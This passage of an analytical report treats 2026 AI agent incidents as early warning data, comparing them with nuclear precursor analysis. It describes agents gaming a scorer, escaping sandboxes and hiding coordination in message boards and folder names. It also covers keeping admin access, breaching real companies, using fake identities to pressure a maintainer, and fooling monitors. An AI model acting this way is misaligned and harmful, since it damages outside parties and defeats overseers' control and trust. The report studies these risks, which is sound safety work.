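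OpenAI and the investigators agreed that the investigation would cover seven questions and the period from 26 June to 13 July. It did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances. The last question matters most to anyone who wants to treat the attack as a stand-in for a catastrophe.

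OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public. It allowed thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, so METR had to paraphrase the rest. METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also admits that it did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some drafting decisions. It stands by its findings, but outsiders have to rely on its account of what the redactions cover.

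The investigation's most serious weakness is probably its reliance on AI analysis. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and nobody could have read them all in six days. The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. One of these AI analysts overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets. The AI analysts tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. For example, one described a deceptive code change at Hugging Face without making clear that it was deceptive. METR saw no sign of deliberate lying but wasn't confident it would have caught any.

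The count of messages comes from server records and is probably about right. The figures on motive, awareness and concealment are rough proportions at best, because they depend on how the AI analysts classified what agents wrote.

### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, an agent gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems. Four of the six involved the same organisation, so three organisations were affected in total.

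The runs were capture-the-flag tasks in test environments from Irregular, a company that works with developers on such evaluations. The prompts described a simulation with no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the agents could get online. They did not have to break through any barrier to do so, and they had no instructions about where not to look for the flag. Each incident involved a different model, and the models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real.

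In one evaluation, Claude Opus 4.7 was attacking a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real website. In four runs it had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company and broke in. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs it eventually recognised in its reasoning that the system was real but carried on. Anthropic's explanation is that the model assumed the real system was part of the challenge, but by Anthropic's own description the model reasoned this way in only two of the four runs.

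Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company, and the agent used credentials from it to get further into the company's infrastructure. Early in the run, the agent had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because its systems showed the year as 2026, which it took as proof that the environment was staged.

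An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. For most of the run, it treated everything it found as simulated. When it worked out that the machine had no connection to the exercise, it concluded that the target was real and stopped.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning a fault in what the models are inclined to do. This is a fair description of the open connection and the false belief that the prompts encouraged. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which kept attacking a company that it had recognised as real. The research model was the newest of the three and behaved best, but Anthropic warns against drawing much from three uncontrolled cases. The rate of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, is a poor measure of propensity because in most runs the agent may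 never have had a reason to look beyond its assigned target.

Anthropic began the review on 23 July and by the next day had identified all three incidents, the earliest of which dated from April. It had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. The details come only from Anthropic, although it was discussing an independent review with METR and Irregular had promised a white paper, according to Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*.

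### The UK AI Security Institute's runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident that month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted a hacking challenge on simulated networks. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. Agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July.

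| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These figures are unusual because they include the total number of runs for each model. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 21% of its runs and Sol in 3%. But the runs were not independent. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. An agent also left accounts, materials and offers of collaboration online, and later agents found and used some of them. A few runs may therefore have increased the number of other runs that went out of bounds.

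In the most serious sequence, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. It also sent people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

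OpenAI's agents had decided against sending a single email to a dataset's owner because they considered it social engineering, whereas this agent invented people to deceive a stranger. It less clearly broke a limit, however, because AISI had opened the internet connection itself and had not told the agents to leave real people alone, and none of them tried to break out of the sandbox. AISI also remains unsure when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. The case is therefore stronger evidence that an agent will deceive people to complete a task than that it will defy an instruction.

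On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and staff shut down all the runs within an hour. By then the activity had been going on for up to three days. The alert came from general network monitoring, because AISI had nothing in place to watch the agents as they worked.

### How the cases compare

Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* adds a case from Meta, which disclosed in August that a testing error had given one of its models internet access. The model then exploited a vulnerability at another company. Without more detail about what the model knew or how it was instructed, the case is weak evidence about propensity.

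Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had grouped different failures together. OpenAI's agents escaped containment, Anthropic and Meta had connected their tests to the internet by accident, and AISI had connected its tests deliberately. "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored", he said. The detection times partly support him. Alerts led both AISI and OpenAI to stop runs in progress, but OpenAI only began to do so on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out.

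| Date | Developer of the model | Setting | Outside systems affected | Who noticed | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From April 2026 | Anthropic | Hacking tests in Irregular's environments | Three unnamed organisations | Anthropic, in a retrospective review | About three months for the earliest incident |
| 11–13 July 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI's own hacking test | Hugging Face, a Modal customer's sandbox and a user account at an unnamed service | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | About two days until Hugging Face cut off access; nine days until OpenAI linked the attack to its agents |
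| 25–28 July 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI | AISI's hacking test | An open-source project, its maintainers and other people online | AISI's security team | Up to three days; about an hour from alert to shutdown |
| Disclosed August 2026 | Meta | A test with accidental internet access | One unnamed company | Not reported | Not reported |

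## The case for counting incidents as early outcome data

Nuclear regulators have had a similar shortage of outcomes for decades. Reactor cores very rarely melt, so counting meltdowns reveals little about how safe the other reactors are. Since 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has therefore studied smaller events at power plants and estimated how close each one came to damaging the core. Supporters of treating AI incidents as early outcome data can argue that the same approach would work for AI, because an incident that falls short of a catastrophe can still be evidence about the risk of one.

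### How nuclear regulators weigh a near miss

The NRC calls such an event a precursor, meaning that it contains some but not all of the steps leading to an accident. Sattison (2004) writes in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* that the programme's first analysts went through about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979 and picked out 169 precursors.

Analysts placed each precursor on an event tree, a diagram that starts from the initial fault and branches at every safety system or operator action that might stop the accident. They set the probability of each failure that had happened to 1 and left the remaining safeguards at their usual failure rates. They then multiplied the probabilities along each path that ends in core damage and added the results. The total is the conditional core damage probability, the chance of core damage given what had already gone wrong.

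NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) generally classes an event as a precursor if it had at least a one-in-a-million chance of leading to an accident, and as a significant precursor if the chance was at least one in a thousand. Events that came closer to an accident therefore count for more. A plain total, such as METR's catalogue of 44 cases, counts every case equally.

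The best-known precursor happened on 24 September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. A false signal cut off the water to one of the steam generators that carry heat away from the reactor. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened. According to NRC's *Precursor Description and Data*, the valve opened and closed nine times and then stuck open, so the reactor kept losing coolant. The operators' gauge still showed plenty of water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. About 20 to 25 minutes later, an operator realised the valve was stuck and closed a backup valve. The plant was running at only 9% power, and the core survived.

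Eighteen months later, much the same chain of events began at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. The relief valve stuck open and the operators cut back the emergency cooling, but this time nobody closed the backup valve soon enough, and part of the core melted. More than a year before the accident, an engineer at the manufacturer had warned in an internal memo that an event like the one at Davis-Besse might well damage the fuel if it happened at full power. Neither the manufacturer nor the NRC had passed this on to the other plants.

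### A worked example

Three fellows of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the NRC, later estimated how often each chain of events should occur in reactors of this make. ACRS (1980) sent Congress these figures:

| Step | Davis-Besse | Three Mile Island |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of normal feedwater, per reactor per year | 3 | 3 |
| Relief valve sticks open | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Nobody had blocked off the relief valve beforehand | 0.5 | 0.5 |
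| Operators cut back the emergency cooling | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| Last step | 0.999 (they close the backup valve) | 0.125 (they fail to close it) |
| Product, per reactor per year | 0.0012 | 0.00015 |

The bottom row gives yearly frequencies. The conditional probability depends only on the last step, because everything above it had already happened. At Davis-Besse, the fellows gave each of three people a 0.1 chance of missing the stuck valve for 20 minutes, so the chance that all three would miss it was 0.1³, or one in a thousand. The reactor at Three Mile Island was producing more heat, which left less time, so they used 0.5 per person there, which gives 0.5³, or one in eight. If missing the valve leads to core damage, the same malfunction was 125 times as likely to cause it at Three Mile Island.

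The NRC also rated the Davis-Besse event at one in a thousand, but this agreement gives little reason to trust the exact number. ACRS called the probability of a past sequence "ill-defined" because it depends on which other sequences the analyst groups it with.

The estimate also depends on whether people make mistakes independently. The fellows gave each of three operators a 0.3 chance of wrongly cutting the cooling, then multiplied those chances to get 0.027. But the operators' procedure told them to cut it, and if that same bad instruction would have misled all three, the figure should be 0.3, about eleven times higher. Representatives of the French utility Électricité de France found a much larger effect when they analysed the whole accident. They put its probability at about 3 in 10 million if the failures were unconnected and as high as 6 in 1,000 if operator errors linked them. AI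 agents that run on the same model are probably even less independent than three people in a control room.

Despite these problems, the method can estimate the risk of an outcome that hasn't happened yet. The NRC lists 15 significant precursors at US plants in 1977 and 1978. Their conditional probabilities add up to about 0.39, which is a rough estimate of the number of accidents to expect from those two years of near misses. The Three Mile Island accident followed in March 1979. The NRC did these calculations after that accident, but the method doesn't require an accident to have occurred first.

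The ratings were much less useful for predicting the kind of accident. Eleven of the 15 events rated higher than the September 1977 event at Davis-Besse, which most resembled Three Mile Island. A 1978 event at the Rancho Seco plant in California rated 0.3 and accounts for most of the 0.39. So precursors may be better evidence that some accident is becoming likely than of what kind it will be.

The nuclear programme also has two advantages that AI developers lack. US law requires plants to report faults in their safety systems, and the NRC keeps inspectors at every plant, so compliance is "virtually absolute", according to Sattison. Its analysts have detailed models of how a reactor fails, including failure rates for pumps and valves. Nobody has measured comparable rates for the steps between an AI agent's escape from a sandbox and a catastrophe.

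### OpenAI's warnings before July

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack describes a series of smaller episodes between 8 May and 5 July, on which this approach can be tried. In the first, which occurred during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive. It had no internet access, so the task was impossible, though OpenAI had not meant it to be. The agent tried to make OpenAI's internal package server fetch outside material. The attempt failed but left a file on the server.

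On 12 May, another agent needed a protein database that it couldn't reach. It guessed that some other agent might have the file and left a note on the package server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, agents probing the server began to find such notes and add their own. They had built a message board two months before the one they used to organise the July attack.

The table compares the main elements of the July events with their earlier occurrences, as OpenAI reports them.

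| Element of the July events | Earlier occurrence | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| A message board shared by isolated agents | From 12–13 May | A team saw an agent using it around 26 May; incident responders saw it on 27 June |
| Internet access through the package server | 26 May | The same team saw forbidden internet access |
| Use of Hugging Face credentials found online | 13 and 26 May | No response reported |
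| Administrator control of the package server | From 26 June | An alert on 27 June, but the run continued; OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July |
| Breaking into Hugging Face's own servers | None reported before July | – |

Every element except the last had already occurred, most of them weeks earlier. In late May, agents used six exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face, and one agent set up a relay for web traffic there. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this activity to the July intrusion, but agents were already using the same company's service without permission.

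OpenAI's staff came closest to acting on these signs on 27 June, when a monitoring tool detected an agent scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to the hacking test ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Agents kept running their own commands on the server until it crashed on 4 July. Even after the crash, OpenAI writes, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand its significance. At Davis-Besse, too, somebody had seen the warning but it hadn't reached the people who could have used it.

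Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the attack. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI removed the agents' shared credential from new runs and blocked the server's known weaknesses. It restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had built a new message board by writing in folder names. To prevent the attack, OpenAI would probably have had to keep the tests paused until it understood why agents kept doing this.

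The sequence also supports weighing incidents by seriousness. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind its internal research model, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly flat. But more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to, had risen sharply, which a count of messages alone would not have shown.

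This is good evidence that smaller incidents can contain the parts of a larger one, but much weaker evidence that they predict one. OpenAI put the sequence together after the attack, when it knew which events to look for. It says that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response "with the benefit of hindsight", but it doesn't say how many similar signals led to nothing. The published sequence is consistent with one attack among 100 training runs that produced signs like these, which would imply a 1% risk, or one attack among only two such runs, which would imply 50%.

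The episodes are also not separate observations. According to OpenAI, the internal research agents that started the July board had been trained while the earlier board and the route to the internet existed. Training had also rewarded similar behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a local social media site that had no option to set the time. The agent found that its browser had full control of the machine, used this to change the timestamp and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs.

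The May episodes may therefore have been a symptom of a tendency the model already had, or they may have helped create it. Either would have been a good reason to intervene. But if the May episodes partly caused the July attack, they may not serve as a warning about models with a different training history. By contrast, the stuck valve at Davis-Besse did not cause the one at Three Mile Island, although the two plants shared a reactor design.

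### Grading incidents without probabilities

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, grades incidents by warning level, so it doesn't need failure rates. The scale runs from Level 0, normal operation, to Level 5, a fundamental compromise of the mechanisms for controlling AI. IST uses "indicators" for kinds of behaviour that would be worrying, such as deception, manipulation, self-preservation and acquiring resources without authorisation, and "indications" for documented cases of them.

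IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI incidents at Level 2. An incident reaches this level when it moves from a test environment into a production environment and several indications point to the same indicator. In these incidents, that indicator was unauthorised resource acquisition. OpenAI's agents had no legitimate reason to reach the internet from their sandboxes, let alone Hugging Face's servers. IST also found deception and manipulation in the AISI case, where an agent invented people to pressure a software maintainer. IST considers this case the most worrying because several indicators appeared together.

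IST mentions another episode that strengthens its argument. An OpenAI model designed for long tasks was told to post its results only to Slack, but it spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox so that it could propose a code change publicly on GitHub. This doesn't seem to have been a hacking test, so an instruction to hack can't easily explain the behaviour.

It is debatable whether the incidents meet the first condition for Level 2. IST writes that they "manifested in deployment, not just in testing", but the agents were all taking tests, and only the systems they reached were in production. An agent that attacked someone while doing ordinary work for a customer would be better evidence of what happens outside tests. The convergence on one indicator is also weaker evidence than it seems, because IST found that all the incidents had the same three enabling conditions: testers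 had switched off some safety filters, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had some path to the internet.

A warning level also contains less information than a conditional probability. IST does not estimate how often Level 2 incidents lead to Level 5, and it gives the same level to six stray runs at Anthropic and an attack by hundreds of agents at OpenAI. The scale therefore can't show that the second link, from incidents to catastrophe, is strong. It is more useful as a rule for when to pay attention, since regulators can agree in advance on how to respond to each level.

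### Cotra's warning shot

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the July attack, wrote in a personal capacity that it was a major warning shot and suggested that it might be the last clear one. She claimed that it was more than halfway to an AI takeover, based on a comparison with the typical reward hack that developers had disclosed six months earlier, in which a single agent edited the tests it had to pass or opened a file of answers. In July, more than a thousand agents worked on joint projects that outlasted individual agents and aimed to undermine the scoring process in general.

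She argues that the behaviour had grown in scale, that agents had become more cooperative with each other and more deceptive, and that their unwanted goals had become more ambitious and longer-term. She thinks another jump of the same size could lead agents to try hard to keep a rogue deployment running inside an AI company. A rogue deployment is a group of agents operating there without the company's permission or oversight.

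Some readers took her to mean that a takeover might be only six months away. In a longer explanation added on 30 August, she makes a narrower claim, that she expects leading agents will probably be capable of establishing a rogue deployment within six months. To take over, the agents would then have to compromise the systems meant to detect them, recruit newer and more capable models, and gain control of the company as its staff handed over more of the work. Governments and armies would also have to depend on the company's AI by then. She acknowledges that the July agents weren't trying very hard to be sneaky, but thinks they easily could have been if they had been trying to fool human investigators instead of an automated scorer.

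Completing half the steps on a path doesn't imply a 50% chance of completing the rest. Suppose that five uncertain steps remain, including the rogue deployment itself. If each has a 50% chance of following from the one before, the chance of completing all five is about 3%. If each has a 90% chance, it is about 59%. These probabilities are invented, and nobody has good estimates. Cotra's account suggests that the steps get easier, since agents that have compromised the monitoring could more easily recruit new models unnoticed. In that case, the chance of completing all five would be closer to 59% than to 3%, but only if agents take the first step.

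The most important reply is that the July agents were trying to pass a test. IST concluded that in all the cases it studied, agents seemed focused on completing their task, or appearing to, rather than on any broader goal. An agent like this has no obvious reason to hold on to power after its run has been scored. Greater skill and better teamwork would make it better at cheating, but wouldn't by themselves give it a reason to run a company.

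This reply is a strong argument against the idea that the attack was a failed takeover. It is less reassuring about the risk, because lasting access also helps agents pass tests. In late June, an agent created a permanent account on the package server. Keys and code that agents had left behind helped other agents regain administrator access on 19 July, and the next day OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. The agents had apparently acquired this access to complete their tasks, but it outlasted the agents that first obtained it.

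The main disagreement is about the agents' motives. Cotra expects that agents will have more reason to keep a hidden foothold as their unwanted goals become more ambitious and longer-term. Her critics can accept her account of the attack's scale and still doubt this. An agent that protected its access after its own task was over, when no other agent's score was at stake, would be strong evidence for her view. OpenAI's published account describes no such case.

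### Whether a criterion event has already happened

If the July attack was itself a criterion event, researchers would not need a proxy. Whether it was depends on how strict the definition's requirements are for harm, persistence and intent.

| Condition | Looser reading | Stricter reading |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Agents entered other people's systems and copied private data: yes | Agents caused grave and lasting damage: no, as far as anyone has disclosed |
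| Persistence | Agents regained access after losing it: yes, inside OpenAI | Agents kept control despite a determined effort to remove them: no |
| Intent | Agents knew they were exceeding their permission: often yes | Agents sought lasting power or wanted to do harm: no evidence |

The July 2026 attack counts as a criterion event under all the looser definitions but none of the stricter ones. The definition used here is strict about harm but doesn't require the agent to want power, so the attack meets every part of it except the harm requirement.

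That exception may be weak evidence of how well anyone was controlling the agents. Their administrator-level access would presumably have let them do much more damage, but that damage wouldn't have helped them with the scorer. With the same access and a different task, the outcome could have been much worse.

The agents' persistence is harder to judge because it was never really tested. They had got back in after a partial repair, but this does not show that they could survive a determined attempt to remove them. Once OpenAI knew what was happening, it closed the evaluations, and by 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the internal model's family. Six days later they found one more version still running and shut that down too. OpenAI does not report that any agent resisted, and the leftover version seems to have been an oversight by staff.

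Researchers still have good reason to keep the strict definition of a catastrophe. The NRC leaves Three Mile Island out of its list of precursors because it damaged the core, and it has never counted Davis-Besse as a core accident, although the two events were similar. Keeping the lists separate lets analysts study how precursors relate to accidents. If researchers relaxed the definition to include the July attack, they would have only one outcome, from one company, and would have chosen the definition after seeing the event. The attack is better treated as a proto-criterion event, though a much more serious one than the 2024 episodes.

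### When suppressing the warning sign doesn't help

A sign that predicts a bad outcome can stop being informative when people act on the sign itself. In the classic example, from medicine, doctors in the 1980s knew that patients who had frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, and many doctors prescribed them, believing this would save lives.

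The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this belief. Its researchers first checked that a drug suppressed the extra beats in each patient, then randomly assigned the patient to the drug or a placebo. Two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, were associated with more deaths even though they had suppressed the extra beats as doctors intended. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo (3.5%).

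Extra heartbeats did go with a higher risk of death in untreated patients, but CAST showed that a substitute outcome can predict the real one and still be a bad guide to whether a treatment works. This is a serious objection to using incidents as outcome data, because AI developers retrain their models and change their systems to prevent incidents.

Suppose an agent oversteps its limits in 10% of runs and people notice half of these cases, so they record incidents in 5% of runs. The developer then trains the model until the recorded rate falls to 0.5%. The agent may now overstep in only 1% of runs, with people still noticing half the cases. Or it may still overstep in 10% of runs but have learned to do so in ways that people notice only one time in 20. The recorded rate would be the same, but the real rate would be ten times higher in the second case. The developer might also respond to the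 lower recorded rate by giving the agent more access, which would make the remaining overstepping more dangerous.

OpenAI's repairs in early July show how this can happen even without retraining. Blocking the old message board removed the visible problem for about a day, but the agents kept trying to communicate and found a less obvious way to do it. OpenAI later found that agents' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran them with the instructions and software that its customers get. This makes those customers safer, but the model is the same, so the low rate is weak evidence of how it would behave with different instructions.

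Training could damage the warning sign more than either of these measures. OpenAI reports that its agents were very open in their written reasoning about their attempts to deceive the scorer, and much of what anyone knows about their motives comes from that text. If developers penalised a model for such reasoning, they might remove the motive, or they might only teach the model not to write it down. They couldn't tell which had happened from a lower count of incidents, just as doctors couldn't tell from a steadier heartbeat which patients the drugs were harming.

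Supporters of incident data can answer that the objection applies only to how developers use the data. After Three Mile Island, nuclear regulators ordered changes to the plants rather than trying to make precursors disappear from the record. Analysts still identified 58 precursors in 1980 and 1981, but the estimated frequency of severe core damage fell from 23 to 1.6 per 10,000 reactor-years. Sattison attributes the lower risk to more reliable systems, extra protection and weaker connections between failures, though he also warns against inferring long-term trends from the figures, because the methods used to calculate them kept changing.

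AI developers could try to do the same by fixing the conditions that lead to incidents and keeping some of their detection methods out of training. They could then put the retrained model in situations where earlier models had overstepped, and check its behaviour with those held-out methods. If it did not overstep, a falling incident rate would be much better evidence that the danger had fallen too.

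## The objection that known incidents are a selected sample

The main objection to using incidents as outcome data is that the known ones are a selected sample, and nobody has a complete list of what AI agents have done. A falling incident rate is therefore reassuring only if people are still finding and publishing incidents as thoroughly as before. Similarly, comparisons between models, developers or months are fair only if people find and publish incidents equally thoroughly for each.

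### Four filters

An agent's tendency to overstep its limits shows up on a public list only if the agent gets an opportunity to overstep them, somebody notices, the developer or tester discloses what happened, and the compiler of the list includes it.

AISI's hacking test in July shows how much incidents depend on opportunity. Scientific American reported that AISI had deliberately switched on internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters to test the agents' maximum capabilities. AISI had also misconfigured some of the prompts. An agent with the same propensities but no internet connection couldn't have deceived any strangers. Heavy use also creates opportunities, so a model with millions of users may have more incidents than a laboratory prototype even if it behaves better in each session.

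Incidents can go undetected for months. Anthropic searched its old test runs only when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to, and found breaches going back to April. This is partly why so many incidents became public in July 2026.

Monitoring doesn't guarantee detection either. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled its existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models, which reason in writing, would find it very hard to do the same. This is reassuring about models whose reasoning someone monitors, but it is little evidence about other models.

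Outsiders can't count the incidents that companies keep private. Some probably exist, since two of the 44 cases in METR's catalogue came from companies that shared them anonymously. Whoever compiles a list also decides what counts. Bouke, for example, accepted only incidents with a primary source and an effect outside the approved scope.

The expected number of incidents on a list is roughly

L = N × o × p × n × d × c

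where N is the number of runs, o is the share of runs that give the agent an opportunity, and p is the probability that it takes the opportunity. The other three terms are the probabilities that somebody notices the incident (n), that the developer discloses it (d) and that the compiler includes it (c). Only p describes the agent's propensity. If two models have the same p, but one of them has twice the value at each of the four filters, it will have 16 times as many incidents on the list.

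### A worked example

Suppose two models each have incidents in 2% of 1,000 runs. Reviewers read a random half of model A's runs and a random tenth of model B's, and recognise every incident they read.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Runs with an incident | 20 | 20 |
| Runs that reviewers read | 500 | 100 |
| Incidents that reviewers see | 10 | 2 |
| Incidents as a share of all runs | 1% | 0.2% |
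| Incidents as a share of runs read | 2% | 2% |

The right denominator for each model's incident rate is the number of runs that somebody read. Model A would look five times as likely to misbehave as model B if we compared only the incident counts, or if we divided them by each model's 1,000 total runs, as in the fifth row. Even with the right denominator, model B's rate is uncertain, because two incidents in 100 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 0.6% to 7%.

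The correction works only if the reviewers choose runs at random. If an automatic alert picks 100 suspicious runs of model B, and these contain 15 of its 20 incidents, 15% of the runs the reviewers read will contain an incident. That would overstate the true rate more than sevenfold.

Selection can bias checks of autonomy measures because developers have good reason to watch their most capable models more closely. If reviewers read more of one model's runs because it has a longer time horizon, known incidents will rise with autonomy scores even if a less capable model behaves equally badly, a problem called criterion contamination. The bias could also go the other way, since a more capable agent may be better at avoiding notice. An analyst therefore can't correct for selection by assuming that known incidents always exaggerate the link between autonomy scores and bad behaviour.

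### What METR's catalogue can support

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* illustrates the filters because it explains where its 44 cases came from. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

The catalogue grades each incident on two scales, overreach and deception. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, for example by breaking out of a sandbox or using resources it wasn't meant to have. Deception covers the steps it took to avoid detection or hide what it had done, such as lying to the user or erasing evidence.

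Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier is for agents that stayed within the bounds of the task. Agents that subverted routine security or monitoring rank higher, and the top tier is for agents that resisted an active human investigation or an effort to shut them down. Claude Opus 4.7 gives each incident a finer score within its tier. The overreach score depends on how hard it would have been for a human to do the same thing, and the deception score on how hard it would have been to discover the deception reliably.

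The tiers are a sensible way to judge proto-criterion events, because an agent that did grave and lasting harm would probably have to defeat the same kinds of oversight. The finer overreach score is less suitable. A more capable agent could score higher simply because it did something harder, even if it was no more willing to exceed its limits. Time horizons also depend on how hard tasks are for people, so the scoring itself would create part of any correlation between the two.

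A smaller problem is that the grader, Claude Opus 4.7, was itself involved in seven of the incidents. The assessment behind the catalogue covered models from four developers, and a grader from one of them might grade its own family of models too leniently or too harshly. METR also acknowledges that public accounts often contain too little information for easy grading.

| Source | Incidents | How they got into the catalogue |
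|---|---|---|
| METR's capability tests | 18 | METR picked the most interesting cases in a quick review |
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 | An AI agent searched public documents, and METR kept every case with enough detail |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 | As for Anthropic's system cards |
| Companies in METR's assessment | 2 | The companies shared them anonymously |

METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests, so the 18 cases in its catalogue are fewer than a fifth of those it could have listed. It also chose them for being interesting, so they probably look more dramatic than the typical case. METR thinks there were probably also failed attempts to cheat.

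The public sources have a different bias, because they depend on how much each developer discloses. Anthropic supplied 21 cases and OpenAI three, perhaps only because Anthropic described more incidents in enough detail for METR to use. The counts therefore don't show how often each company's agents misbehave. A developer could lower its count by writing vaguer reports, so a ranking based on this catalogue would penalise companies for being open.

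Of Anthropic's 21 cases, one came from the system card for Opus 4.6, seven from the card for Opus 4.7 and 13 from the card for Mythos Preview, whose time horizon is at the edge of what METR can measure. These counts don't establish that misbehaviour rises with autonomy, because the catalogue doesn't record how many runs Anthropic had for each model, how many it read or how it chose which incidents to describe.

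The catalogue is much better evidence that certain behaviour exists. One well-documented case is enough to show that an agent can deceive its user in a particular way, however many other cases are missing. Of the 44 incidents, 25 combined overreach with deception, and in five the agent took active steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. Some incidents came close in severity to what an agent would need to set up a minimal rogue deployment, though METR thinks the agents' observed abilities fell well short of keeping one running against a determined effort to shut it down.

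The worst known incident sets a minimum for how bad incidents have become, because selection can hide worse incidents but can't make a well-documented one less serious. METR found that none of the 44 agents had effectively disabled monitors or erased evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every one of them. This is only weak evidence that agents never do such things, because an agent that succeeded would be the least likely to end up in the catalogue. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or didn't catch.

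METR concluded more broadly that agents facing hard tasks "routinely" took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them, or to appear to have completed them. The 44 cases alone could not support a claim about frequency. But METR had other evidence, including non-public information from the companies and the results of its own adversarial tests, so the claim may well be right.

### The fivefold rise in public reports

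The best-known evidence of a trend comes from the Loss of Control Observatory, an AISI-funded project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London. It collects reports from people who use AI systems in ordinary life and work. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) explains the project's method and reports that monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold. The data cover five months, from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026.

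The researchers searched the social media site X for posts that mentioned AI together with words suggesting misbehaviour or alarm, and kept those with an image or a link to a chat. An AI model then screened out clearly irrelevant posts. Claude Opus 4.6 scored the rest from 0 to 9 for evidence of scheming or related behaviour, such as plain disobedience. The researchers define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. A post counted if it scored at least 5, which required clear evidence and a scheming-related explanation that was more plausible than a mundane one.

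| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 |
| Posts left after screening | 183,420 |
| Posts scoring 5 or more | 895 |
| Separate incidents after merging duplicates | 698 |

Almost three quarters of the 698 incidents scored exactly 5, so a slightly stricter cutoff would have removed most of them. The researchers checked the scoring against human judgement on 52 posts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Opus 4.6's agreement with the human consensus was 0.77, which is respectable given that the two human reviewers' agreement with each other was 0.70. The same model scored every post, so a change of grader can't explain the rise.

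Monthly incidents rose about 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. To check whether people were just talking more about AI, the researchers looked at two other trends. The number of posts that passed the screening rose 1.7-fold, and the number that mentioned AI and reacted negatively rose 1.3-fold. Both grew much more slowly than incidents, which is decent evidence that general interest in AI misbehaviour can't account for the whole increase.

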